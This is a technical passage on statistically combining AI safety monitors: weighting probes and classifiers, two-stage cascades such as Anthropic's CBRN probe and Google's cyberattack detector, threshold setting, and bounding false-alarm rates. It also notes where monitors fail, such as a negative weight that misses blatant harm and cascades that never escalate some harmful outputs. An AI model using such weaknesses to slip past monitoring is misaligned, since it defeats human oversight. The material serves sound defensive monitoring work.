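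Logistic regression also treats the step from 8 to 9 on an ordinal score as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Treating equal steps alike is more plausible if each score is first converted to a normal quantile based on how rare it is among benign outputs.

Another remedy is to require that the estimated chance of harm never fall as a score rises. The usual method is isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. If 2 of 10 outputs with a total score of 17 are harmful, but only 1 of 10 with a total of 18, it pools the groups and gives both a chance of 3 in 20. This would prevent scores of 9 and 8 from ranking above 9 and 9. It would also discard information if the monitors share false alarms but not misses, since a lower score from one of them can then indicate a higher chance of harm.

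Smoothing lets each example count partly towards neighbouring cells. A cruder version adds a small constant to every cell, which distorts the likelihood ratios when the classes differ in size. With 50 harmful and 10,000 benign examples, adding half an example to each cell gives every empty cell a likelihood ratio of about 100, regardless of its position in the table.

Zheng, Li and Yu (2026), in *Maximum smoothed likelihood method for the combination of multiple diagnostic tests*, assume that the likelihood ratio is some non-decreasing function of a weighted sum. They smooth the data and fit the function by isotonic regression for each candidate set of weights. The function's shape does not affect the ranking, but leaving it free prevents a wrong shape from distorting the weights. In their simulations, the method was more accurate than existing ones. They designed it for continuous measurements,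 so it would need some adaptation for whole-number scores with many ties.

Plain averaging estimates no weights, so it needs no harmful examples, only benign ones to put the two monitors' scores on the same scale. It is probably the safest choice when the monitors are of similar quality and only a few dozen harmful examples are available. Logistic regression becomes attractive with a few hundred examples, or when one monitor is clearly better than the other.

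### When one detector is weaker

Pair monitor A with a weaker monitor C, whose harmful and benign means are only 1 apart instead of 2. C has an AUC of 0.76. Let both have a standard deviation of 1, and let their scores correlate at ρ in both classes. If A's score has a weight of 1 and C's a weight of w, the class means of the sum are 2 + w apart and its variance is 1 + w² + 2ρw, so

separation = (2 + w) / √(1 + w² + 2ρw).

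The separation is largest when w = (1 − 2ρ) / (2 − ρ). The table gives the results, with TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%. Monitor A alone has a separation of 2 and a TPR of 13.8%.

| Correlation ρ | Separation, equal weights | TPR | Best weight on C | Separation, best weight | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 16.6% | 0.50 | 2.24 | 19.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.90 | 11.6% | 0.29 | 2.07 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 8.7% | 0 | 2.00 | 13.8% |
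| 0.8 | 1.58 | 6.6% | −0.50 | 2.24 | 19.7% |

Averaging A and C with equal weights is better than using A alone only if their correlation is below 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging in C, the weaker detector, reduces the number of harmful outputs caught from 14 to 9 per 100. It is best to ignore C at that correlation, because harmful and benign outputs with the same score from A get the same score from C on average. Harmful outputs score 2 higher than benign ones on A, and with a correlation of 0.5, that predicts a difference of 1 on C, which is C's entire average difference between harmful and benign outputs.

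More generally, the best weight on the weaker detector reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of its separation to the stronger detector's. But even if the errors are independent, an equal average of the two scores beats the stronger detector only when the weaker one has at least 41% of the stronger one's separation.

McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they averaged their probe's scores with those of language models. Most combinations did better than the probe alone, but the one that used a very small prompted model, Gemma-3-1B, did much worse. They report mean AUCs of about 0.92 for the probe and 0.71 for the small model. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, those AUCs correspond to separations of about 1.95 and 0.80, so an equally weighted average would do worse than the probe alone at any positive correlation.

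### Why a negative weight is fragile

At a correlation of 0.8, the best rule subtracts half of C's score from A's, because C's score now contains much information about A's errors. When A mistakenly gives a benign output a high score, C usually does too, so the subtraction cancels part of A's error.

*Statistical analysis of a Bayesian classifier based on the expression of miRNAs*, a paper on small RNA molecules as disease markers, works through the extreme case where a second measure doesn't differ between the classes. Adding this measure only adds noise if it is uncorrelated with the useful one, but if the two correlate, subtracting the right multiple of it removes their shared noise. A second detector that is useless by itself but has a correlation of 0.8 with A would therefore reduce the standard deviation of A's errors to 0.6 and raise its separation from 2 to 3.33.

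But the gain depends on the correlation staying the same. If a developer fixes the weight on C at −0.5 and the correlation drops to 0.69 in deployment, the combination is no better than A alone. At a correlation of 0.5, its separation is 1.73. False alarms are a bigger worry, because if the correlation among benign outputs falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% gives an FPR of 0.83%. In the deployment of a million outputs, that means about 8,300 false alarms instead of 1,000.

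A negative weight can also make the rule miss the most blatant cases. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold on A's score minus half of C's is 2.07. An output with a hidden score of 3.5 from A and 0 from C totals 3.5 and is flagged, but one with 3.5 from both totals 1.75 and is not. If the deployment contains a kind of harm that sends both scores very high, and the examples used for fitting did not, the rule will miss it.

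Small samples make the sign of the weight hard to determine. If a developer measures a correlation of 0.5 among 30 harmful outputs, the true value could plausibly be between 0.17 and 0.73. If the correlation is the same in both classes, the best weight on C ranges from +0.36 to −0.36. Benign outputs can narrow the range, but only if their correlation matches that of harmful outputs. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a study of scans that track how fast the stomach empties, also found that the best weights varied widely in small samples.

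When a fit gives the weaker detector a negative weight, it is usually safer to drop that detector by setting its weight to zero. If the correlation really is a stable 0.8, dropping it means catching about 6 fewer of every 100 harmful outputs.

### Sending only suspicious outputs to the second detector

So far both detectors have scored every output. If one of them is a large language model, this can cost nearly as much as running the monitored model itself. A two-stage check, or cascade, runs a cheap detector on everything and escalates only the outputs above some threshold to the costly one. The average cost per output is

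cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage.

When harmful outputs are rare, the share escalated is practically the same as the first stage's FPR.

If the system flags only outputs that both stages find suspicious, then

TPR of the system = TPR of first stage × share of escalated harmful outputs that the second stage flags.

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the whole system's TPR can't exceed the first stage's. If monitor A escalates 10% of benign outputs, it also escalates 76% of harmful ones, and the other 24% never reach the second stage. Escalating 5% of benign outputs lowers the system's maximum TPR to 64%, and escalating 1% lowers it to 37%.

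Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, study this arrangement in breast cancer screening, where an AI program could rule out the least suspicious mammograms and leave the rest to a radiologist. Because the program's threshold is fixed, the ROC curve of the combination stops at the program's false positive rate. They prove that the area under this curve grows with the correlation among patients with cancer and shrinks with the correlation among healthy patients.

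This is because such a cascade works like the both-flag rule, where correlation on diseased cases raises the TPR and correlation on healthy cases raises the FPR.

The next table shows the size of these effects for monitors A and B. A escalates 10% of benign outputs, and B flags escalated outputs that score above the threshold at which B alone would have an FPR of 1%. B alone would catch 37% of harmful outputs at that threshold.

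| Correlation among benign | Correlation among harmful | TPR of the system | FPR of the system | TPR of one monitor at the same FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28% | 0.10% | 14% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 37% | 0.10% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% | 0.52% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 28% | 0.91% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 37% | 0.91% | 36% |

In the second row, A removes 90% of B's false alarms and almost none of its correct flags. In the fourth row, A removes few of B's false alarms but about a quarter of its correct flags, so the system does worse than a single monitor with a stricter threshold. When both correlations are 0.8, the cascade saves 90% of the compute needed to run B but is barely better at detection than one monitor.

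The second stage can still use the first score. At a correlation of 0.5 in both classes, averaging A and B on every output catches 22% of harmful outputs at an FPR of 0.1%. Averaging them only on the 10% of outputs that A escalates loses fewer than one in 300 of those catches, because an output with a low score from A almost never has an average above the threshold. The second stage can catch at most the 76% of harmful outputs that A escalates, but this limit hardly matters at this FPR. It would matter if B were good enough to catch most harmful outputs by itself.

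Mastrianni and colleagues checked their theory on existing mammograms. One test set contained 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The AI program had an AUC of 0.789, below the radiologists' 0.847, and their scores correlated at 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the others. Alone, the radiologists had a TPR of 76.3% and an FPR of 23.2%. Ruling out images that scored below one of the program's thresholds would have kept 72.3% of the images with cancer and 30% of the others, lowering the TPR to 62.2% and the FPR to 6.6%.

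If the errors had been independent, the TPR would have been 55.2%, with an FPR of about 7.0%. Assuming independence would therefore have understated the cascade's performance, whereas it greatly overstated the performance of repeated stool tests. The mammograms had the favourable pattern, with errors clearly correlated among the cancers and almost uncorrelated among the other images. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would keep the same threshold if they knew that a program had already removed the easy cases. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, but a trained classifier's threshold would stay where the developer set it.

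A first stage can also rule cases in by flagging the outputs with the highest scores without a second check. Both correlations then have the opposite effect, and the whole system's FPR can't be lower than the first stage's. When one output in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold for automatic flags has to be extremely strict.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of this kind to stop Claude from giving help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses the probe and the small language-model classifier, the less correlated pair that had done best in their tests. They combined the two detectors' logits, which are the logs of the odds that each detector's probability implies:

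combined logit = α × first logit + (1 − α) × second logit.

Tuning α on the test set probably inflated the result only a little, because equal weights did almost as well for this pair of detectors.

In the production version, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final logit for that exchange is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

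Anthropic evaluated the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. The paper does not report a PPV. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct, so the PPV would be at most 20%.

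Most of the saving comes from the probe, which uses very little compute. The team's previous cascade used a language model for both stages. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average exchange used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute of a second-stage run, 77% of it in the first stage. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055. This is consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

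It is less clear that the new system also detects more. People paid to look for weaknesses found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous cascade. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 failures on average, so one failure is weak evidence of an improvement. The new system refused slightly more production traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. These results are consistent with the new system protecting about as well as the old one while using an eighth of the compute.

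### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts a request if a probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper threshold. Requests in between go to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict replaces the probe's.

The performance measure was a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the selected probe. Passing about 8% of requests to a language model brought the error below both figures. A cascade with Flash could also achieve a lower error than Flash alone with roughly one-fiftieth of the computation.

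The breakdown by type of request suggests that the combination helps because the two detectors have different weaknesses. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, compared with 14.1% for Flash. But it missed 26% of the conversations that turned harmful over several turns, compared with only 13.5% for Flash.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on separate validation data but identified the best amount of escalation from the test results. False alarms would still outnumber correct detections in a setting like the worked example, because Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, which would be about 3,000 false alarms per million.

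### Which outputs to escalate

McKenzie and colleagues also escalate the cases where the probe is least certain, but they define these as the conversations with scores closest to the median. A language model then scores the middle k% of conversations, and the system averages that score with the probe's. The other conversations keep the probe's score.

A cascade that ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on 40% of the conversations performed as well as running that model on all of them. Cascades typically matched a language model's performance with a third to a half of the computation. The best single monitor was a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, and no cascade clearly beat it.

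The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median score lay roughly where the two classes meet. When harmful outputs are rare, the median output is an ordinary benign one. In the deployment of monitors A and B, the 10% of outputs closest to A's median would include about 1 of the 100 harmful outputs, while the 10% with the highest scores would include 76. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend routing around the median in a real deployment. They suggest using probes as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%, where the probes catch far more than at 1% and a false alarm only adds some computation.

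## Choosing members, weights and threshold without reusing the test data

A developer who combines monitors has to choose which ones to include, how to weight their scores and where to set the threshold. All three choices usually rely on labelled examples, and each tends to favour whatever happened to do well on those examples. The chosen combination will therefore look better on them than on new examples, and the difference is called optimism.

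*RiGoR* (Kerr, Meisner and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting guidelines for medical risk models, distinguishes two sources of optimism that researchers sometimes conflate. Resubstitution bias comes from measuring a model's performance on the data used to set its weights. Model-selection bias comes from using the data to decide which model to fit. Correcting the first doesn't remove the second (*Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction*).

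### The best of twenty combinations

Suppose a developer tests 20 combinations on the same 100 harmful outputs, and each has a true TPR of 60%. The measured TPRs will scatter around 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the combinations' errors are independent, the highest measured TPR will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 9 percentage points, above the true value. The combination with that result will seem to catch 69% of harmful outputs but will catch only 60% of new ones.

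The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of monitors. Sixteen monitors form 120 pairs, and the best of 120 independent candidates would appear about 13 points better than it is. Quadrupling the number of harmful outputs halves this overestimate. Apollo Research's best subsets were chosen from 16 judges, so their results are overestimated in the same way.

In practice, the optimism is smaller because combinations miss many of the same outputs. If the 100 harmful outputs happen to include many blatant ones, all 20 TPRs rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage. If the results of each pair of combinations on harmful outputs have a phi coefficient of r, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − r). The 9 points become 6.5 at a phi of 0.5 and 2.9 at a phi of 0.9. The shared luck still makes the winner's TPR uncertain, but the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

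*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the 9 points to about 6. Accounting for similarity let the paper guarantee accurate results for about four times as many models on the same test set. That test set had 50,000 images, but few developers have even a thousand harmful outputs.

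The calculation also assumes that no combination is truly better than another. If the true TPRs vary with a standard deviation of 4.9 points too, the winner's measured TPR will be about 13 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real.

Optimism can grow much faster when each test result influences what the developer tries next. Mania and colleagues give an error of order √(log(k)/n) for k candidates fixed in advance and n test items, but the error can reach order √(k/n) when the developer chooses candidates in response to earlier results. A simple strategy that reaches the higher rate resembles testing many models and combining those that did well, which is a natural way to assemble a set of monitors.

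### Fitting the weights

With only two detectors, fitting the weights usually inflates the performance estimate only slightly, because similar weights rank outputs in almost the same order. If monitors A and B have independent errors, their 50:50 and 60:40 averages correlate at 0.98 within each class. Trying 20 weights for one pair therefore inflates the estimate much less than trying 20 separate combinations of detectors.

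A rough formula shows how the optimism grows with the number of detectors. Assume that scores are normal with the same spread and correlations in both classes, and that benign examples are plentiful enough to measure these accurately. Fitting the weights of p detectors to n harmful examples then overstates the separation by about

(p − 1) / (n × separation).

The numerator is p − 1 because only the relative sizes of the weights affect the ranking. If A and B correlate at 0.5, their combined separation is 2.31. With 50 harmful examples, the formula gives an excess of 0.009, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Ten detectors with the same combined separation would have an excess of 0.08, which adds about 3 percentage points.

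Reusing the test data is a much bigger problem for more flexible rules. If a developer builds a 100-cell table of likelihood ratios and tests it on the same data, the rule will always catch a harmful example that is alone in its cell, even if benign outputs are just as likely to get those scores.

### What data-driven thresholds did to a depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is a nine-question screening test for depression, scored from 0 to 27. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used it to measure how much accuracy is overstated when a threshold is chosen and tested on the same data. The paper pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated them as a whole population. In that population, a cutoff of 8 gave the highest TPR minus FPR, with a sensitivity of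 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

The team then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample, they chose the cutoff that maximized TPR minus FPR and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of a cutoff of 8 in the population.

| People per sample | Expected number with depression | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points |
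| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points |

In samples of 100, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% were 8. In samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% were 8. When the team instead used a cutoff of 8 in every sample, the average errors in sensitivity and specificity were at most 0.8 points. The bias therefore came from choosing the cutoff on the sample, and small samples made it worse.

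Sensitivity was overestimated more than specificity, mainly because only a tenth of the people had depression. Harmful outputs are usually the rarer class in a developer's data too, so most of the overestimation will be in the TPR.

These figures slightly understate the problem. A cutoff of 8 maximizes TPR minus FPR in the population, so a cutoff chosen from a sample can do no better than 8 on new people. The optimism in TPR minus FPR is therefore at least 7.0 points in samples of 100 (6.4 plus 0.6) and at least 1.2 points in samples of 1,000.

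Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, found the same effect in simulations with different sample sizes, prevalences and distributions of test results. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the cutoff that looked best appeared to give about 90% for each in samples of 40, and about 86% in samples of 200. Choosing the cutoff from a fitted distribution or a smoothed ROC curve reduced the bias, but these methods did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

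Random variation in cutoffs can also look like a real difference between groups. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each kind of harm, with 20 examples of each, could make the same mistake.

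### Why TPR minus FPR picks the wrong threshold

Even with unlimited data, maximizing TPR minus FPR (the Youden index) is a poor rule when harm is rare, because it gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In the deployment of one million outputs, one point of TPR is one more harmful output caught, while one point of FPR is 9,999 more false alarms.

The index is highest at the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that a harmful output and a benign one are equally likely to receive that score. For monitor A, that threshold is a hidden score of 1, halfway between the class means. The TPR there is 84% and the FPR is 16%, so monitor A would catch 84 harmful outputs and raise about 159,000 false alarms.

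To minimize the total cost of errors, a developer should instead set the threshold where

likelihood ratio = (1 − π) / π × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this equals 1 only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. More generally, prevalence alone fixes the cost ratio behind the Youden index, so the ratio may not match what the decision maker wants (Smits, 2010, *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*).

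If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio at the threshold should be about 10. Monitor A then catches 44 harmful outputs with about 15,700 false alarms, for a total loss of about 72,000, counting each false alarm as 1. The threshold from the Youden index gives a loss of about 175,000, which is more than the 100,000 from flagging nothing.

A developer who can't quantify how bad each type of error is can set the highest tolerable FPR, use benign outputs to find the threshold that gives that rate, and then measure the TPR on harmful outputs. Because the harmful examples aren't used to choose the threshold, choosing it doesn't bias the measured TPR upward.

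### Separate data for fitting, threshold and test

The most reliable way to avoid optimistic performance estimates is to use each labelled output for only one purpose. The developer chooses the members and weights on a fitting set, sets the threshold on a second set and evaluates the finished combination on a test set. Kerr (2021), in *Combining Biomarkers and Developing Risk Models*, allows "one look" at the test set. If the developer adjusts the weights after a disappointing result, the test set becomes part of the fitting data, and the next result on it will be optimistic.

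Choosing the threshold requires only benign outputs, so the harmful examples have to be divided into only two sets, one for fitting and one for testing. Even this split reduces precision. If all 200 harmful outputs are used for testing, a TPR of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.8 points. If half of them go to fitting, the interval widens to about ±9.6 points, and the weights are also less precise than if they were fitted on all 200.

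Benign outputs are much easier to collect, because nearly all ordinary traffic is benign and the developer can use it unlabelled. If a harmful output in that traffic gets a high score, the developer will set the threshold slightly too high. This lowers the TPR somewhat, but it doesn't push the FPR above the limit.

### Nested cross-validation

With only 50 harmful examples, setting half aside may leave too few either to choose a combination or to test it. Cross-validation uses every example for both. It divides the data into, say, five parts, fits on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. But if a developer compares 20 combinations this way and reports the best result, that result is optimistic because the same examples were used to choose the combination and to test it. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification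 models* notes a tendency to report this figure.

Nested cross-validation puts all the choices inside a second loop:

1. Divide the data into five parts, each with 10 of the 50 harmful examples, and set one part aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four parts to choose the members and the weighting method, then fit the weights and set the threshold on those four parts.
3. Measure the result on the part set aside.
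4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five results.

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tested cross-validation on artificial data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. When they used the same ordinary cross-validation to tune one type of classifier and estimate its error, the estimate was below 30% on 38% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to the true error.

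The method needs no extra examples and little computation, since the detectors' scores stay the same and only the combining rule is refitted. It does not enlarge the sample, so the TPR from 50 harmful examples still has an uncertainty of about ±14 points.

The estimate also applies to the whole procedure of choosing and fitting, not to the particular combination the developer will deploy. The procedure may select monitors A and B in one round and A and C in another. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which compared 124 variants of classifiers, accepts nested cross-validation for tuning a setting within one method but says more research is needed before recommending it for choosing between methods. An average over different methods is hard to interpret. The same difficulty arises when choosing members, so the developer should treat the choice as unsettled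 if the selected members differ across the five rounds.

### A bootstrap that repeats every choice

The bootstrap estimates the optimism directly and subtracts it. Kerr describes the steps for a model whose form is fixed in advance. For a combination of monitors, they would be:

1. Choose and fit the combination on all the data, and record its TPR on the same data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all.
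3. Repeat every choice on the new sample, including the members, the weights and the threshold.
4. Measure the resulting combination on the new sample and on the original data. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat several hundred times, average the differences and subtract the average from the TPR in step 1.

If the chosen combination catches 69% of harmful outputs and the average difference is 6 points, the corrected TPR is 63%.

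Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. A developer who keeps the original members and refits only the weights removes the resubstitution bias but leaves the model-selection bias, which is probably larger. The whole choice therefore has to follow a written rule that a program can repeat, so the developer can't pick a pair because its ROC curve looks good. Kerr also warns that it isn't entirely clear how well the correction works when it includes the choice of model.

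*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* describes a related method that saves computation by resampling finished predictions without refitting any weights. The developer cross-validates every combination once and records which outputs each one flags. The developer then draws random samples of the outputs, picks the combination that performs best on each sample, and measures it on the outputs that the sample left out.

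The bootstrap methods need no separate test set, but they can't add kinds of harm that are missing from the original examples. A fresh test set is still more convincing when there are enough harmful examples to build one.

### Keeping near-duplicates together

All these methods assume that the test examples are new to the combination. A random split can break this assumption if the data contain several versions of the same request. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one public dataset also appeared in its training set. Removing them lowered the probe's TPR only slightly, from 71.9% to 70.7%, at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%. The effect could be much larger for a flexible classifier that memorizes its training examples.

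The remedy is to keep each source entirely on one side of the split. A source might be a user, a request with all its paraphrases, or an agent's task with all its attempts. In the *StepShield* data, all the trajectories from one incident pattern should stay together. Cross-validation should likewise hold out whole sources, and the bootstrap should resample whole sources.

Splitting this way shows how little independent data there may be. Suppose 100 harmful outputs come from 20 sources with five outputs each, and a detector's results on two outputs from the same source correlate at 0.5. Each source then counts as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67, independent outputs, by the same formula used for the effective number of detectors. The 100 outputs therefore carry as much information about the TPR as 33 independent ones, and the 95% interval for a TPR of 60% widens from ±9.6 to about ±17 points.

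### Bounding the FPR

The test set also has to show that the FPR is low enough. If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent benign outputs produce no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

This gives the 95% upper bound of about 3/n used earlier, so confirming that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.008% requires 37,500 benign outputs with no false alarms.

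A detector that meets the ceiling can easily fail this test. If its true FPR is 0.004%, half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 37,500 benign outputs. With a larger sample, a detector can produce a few false alarms and still pass.

| False alarms observed | 95% upper bound on the FPR | Benign outputs needed for a bound of 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 37,500 |
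| 1 | 4.7/n | 59,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 79,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 131,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 212,000 |

With 212,000 outputs and up to 10 false alarms allowed, the same detector would pass about 76% of the time. The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, since adding outputs until the result looks good would make the bound too low.

The outputs must also be independent, and each must be the unit that an alarm acts on. In Gao's example, a harmless task has ten occasions for an alarm, each with an FPR of 5%. If the occasions are independent, the monitor raises at least one alarm on 40% of such tasks. Depending on how the occasions are related, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If one alarm stops the whole task, the developer should count each task once, using its highest score.

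The reasoning behind the 3/n bound fails if the developer used the same benign outputs to set the threshold. If the threshold was fixed in advance, a high FPR would probably have produced some false alarms, so seeing none is evidence that the FPR is low. But a developer can make the false alarms disappear by raising the threshold, even with a useless detector, so a count of zero is then not evidence of a low FPR.

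The bound is wrong if those outputs were also used to choose between combinations. A combination with a true FPR of 0.008% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 37,500 benign outputs. Among 20 such combinations with independent errors, the chance that at least one raises no false alarms is 64%.

### Thresholds from ranked benign scores

If the combination and its weights are already fixed, a different calculation can use the same benign sample both to set the threshold and to bound the FPR. This calculation comes from Neyman–Pearson classification, which seeks the highest TPR while keeping the FPR below a limit with a stated probability.

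Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated a detector with the same score distributions as monitor A, in 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each. In each dataset, they used the obvious method of choosing the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of no more than 5%. The true FPR was below 5% only about half the time, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

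Their solution chooses the threshold by rank. Suppose the developer scores n benign outputs and flags new outputs that score above the r-th highest. The true FPR exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the n scores fall in the top α of the benign distribution. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so

chance that the FPR exceeds α = sum, for i from 0 to r − 1, of C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

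where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The developer picks the largest r for which this chance is at most, say, 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

With r = 1, the threshold is the highest benign score and the chance is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the smallest usable sample is again about 3/α. A 5% limit requires 59 benign outputs, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Only the threshold sample has to be this large. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of fitting data, although poor weights will still reduce the TPR.

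Setting the threshold on a small sample also lowers TPR, because the threshold has to include a safety margin. The next table shows the reduction for monitor A with a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence.

| Benign outputs for the threshold | False alarms allowed among them | Average true FPR | TPR of monitor A at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.033% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 9.8% |
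| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 12.7% |
| Unlimited | – | 0.1% | 13.8% |

Ordinal scores can tie, but Gao shows that the guarantee still holds if the system flags only scores strictly above the chosen one. If the chosen score is 8, the monitor should flag 9 and 10. If it is the top score, the monitor cannot flag anything, as would happen with Hanley and McNeil's CT reader under an FPR limit of 1%.

Gao applied the rule to probes on four datasets. One had only 23 independent benign units for setting the threshold, too few for a limit of either 5% or 10%, so the rule set no threshold. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that encounter malicious instructions in their data, thresholds meant to keep the FPR below 10% gave FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of domain, and an FPR of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2% if both sets of tasks had come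 from the same distribution.

It doesn't guarantee a useful TPR either. Another probe on AgentDojo had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% limit.

### Conformal risk control

A less strict rule controls the FPR on average instead of with high probability. The CRC monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses this rule, which is called conformal risk control. It scores an output repeatedly as the model writes it and raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer counts how many of n complete benign outputs would raise an alarm at any step, and picks the most sensitive threshold for which

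(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 allows for the next benign output raising a false alarm. If benign outputs in the sample and in deployment come from the same distribution, the true FPR stays within the limit on average over the samples the developer might have drawn.

For a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 benign outputs, this rule allows 9 false alarms, whereas the ranking rule allows 4. The smallest usable sample falls from 2,995 to 999 at this limit, and from about 37,500 to 12,499 at a limit of 0.008%. The drawback is that the true FPR of any particular threshold may exceed the limit. With 9 false alarms allowed among 10,000 outputs, it exceeds 0.1% about 46% of the time, usually by a modest amount. This may be acceptable for a team that sets many thresholds and cares about its total number of false alarms, but a team that sets one threshold and has a firm limit needs the ranking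 rule or the paper's own high-probability version.

Both versions kept false alarms within their limits in the paper's experiments on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, but the reported limits start at 5%, which is far too high when harmful outputs are rare. How many harmful outputs they caught depended heavily on the underlying detector. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, the CRC monitor with a 20% limit caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the detector was trained for the task. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, with Llama Guard as the detector, it caught 32%. A more complex rule that used the history of the same scores caught 54%, but raised its alarms later.

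The developer can use the same method to limit the share of harmful outputs that the monitor misses, by counting misses among harmful examples instead of false alarms among benign ones. With 100 harmful examples and a limit of 20%, the rule allows 19 misses. But the method then no longer limits the FPR. To catch 80% of harmful outputs, monitor A would need an FPR of about 12%, which means roughly 123,000 false alarms in the deployment.

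## Comparing the combination with a single detector by ROC curves

Once the weights and threshold of a combination are fixed, the second detector is justified only if the combination catches more harmful outputs than a single detector could under the same conditions.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

The combination and the single detector should score the same outputs, because one test set may contain more blatant harm than another. They should also be compared at the same FPR. Metz describes two equally skilled radiologists, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest suspicion. That radiologist finds more cancers but also causes more needless biopsies. AI monitors differ in the same way. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), the models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates.

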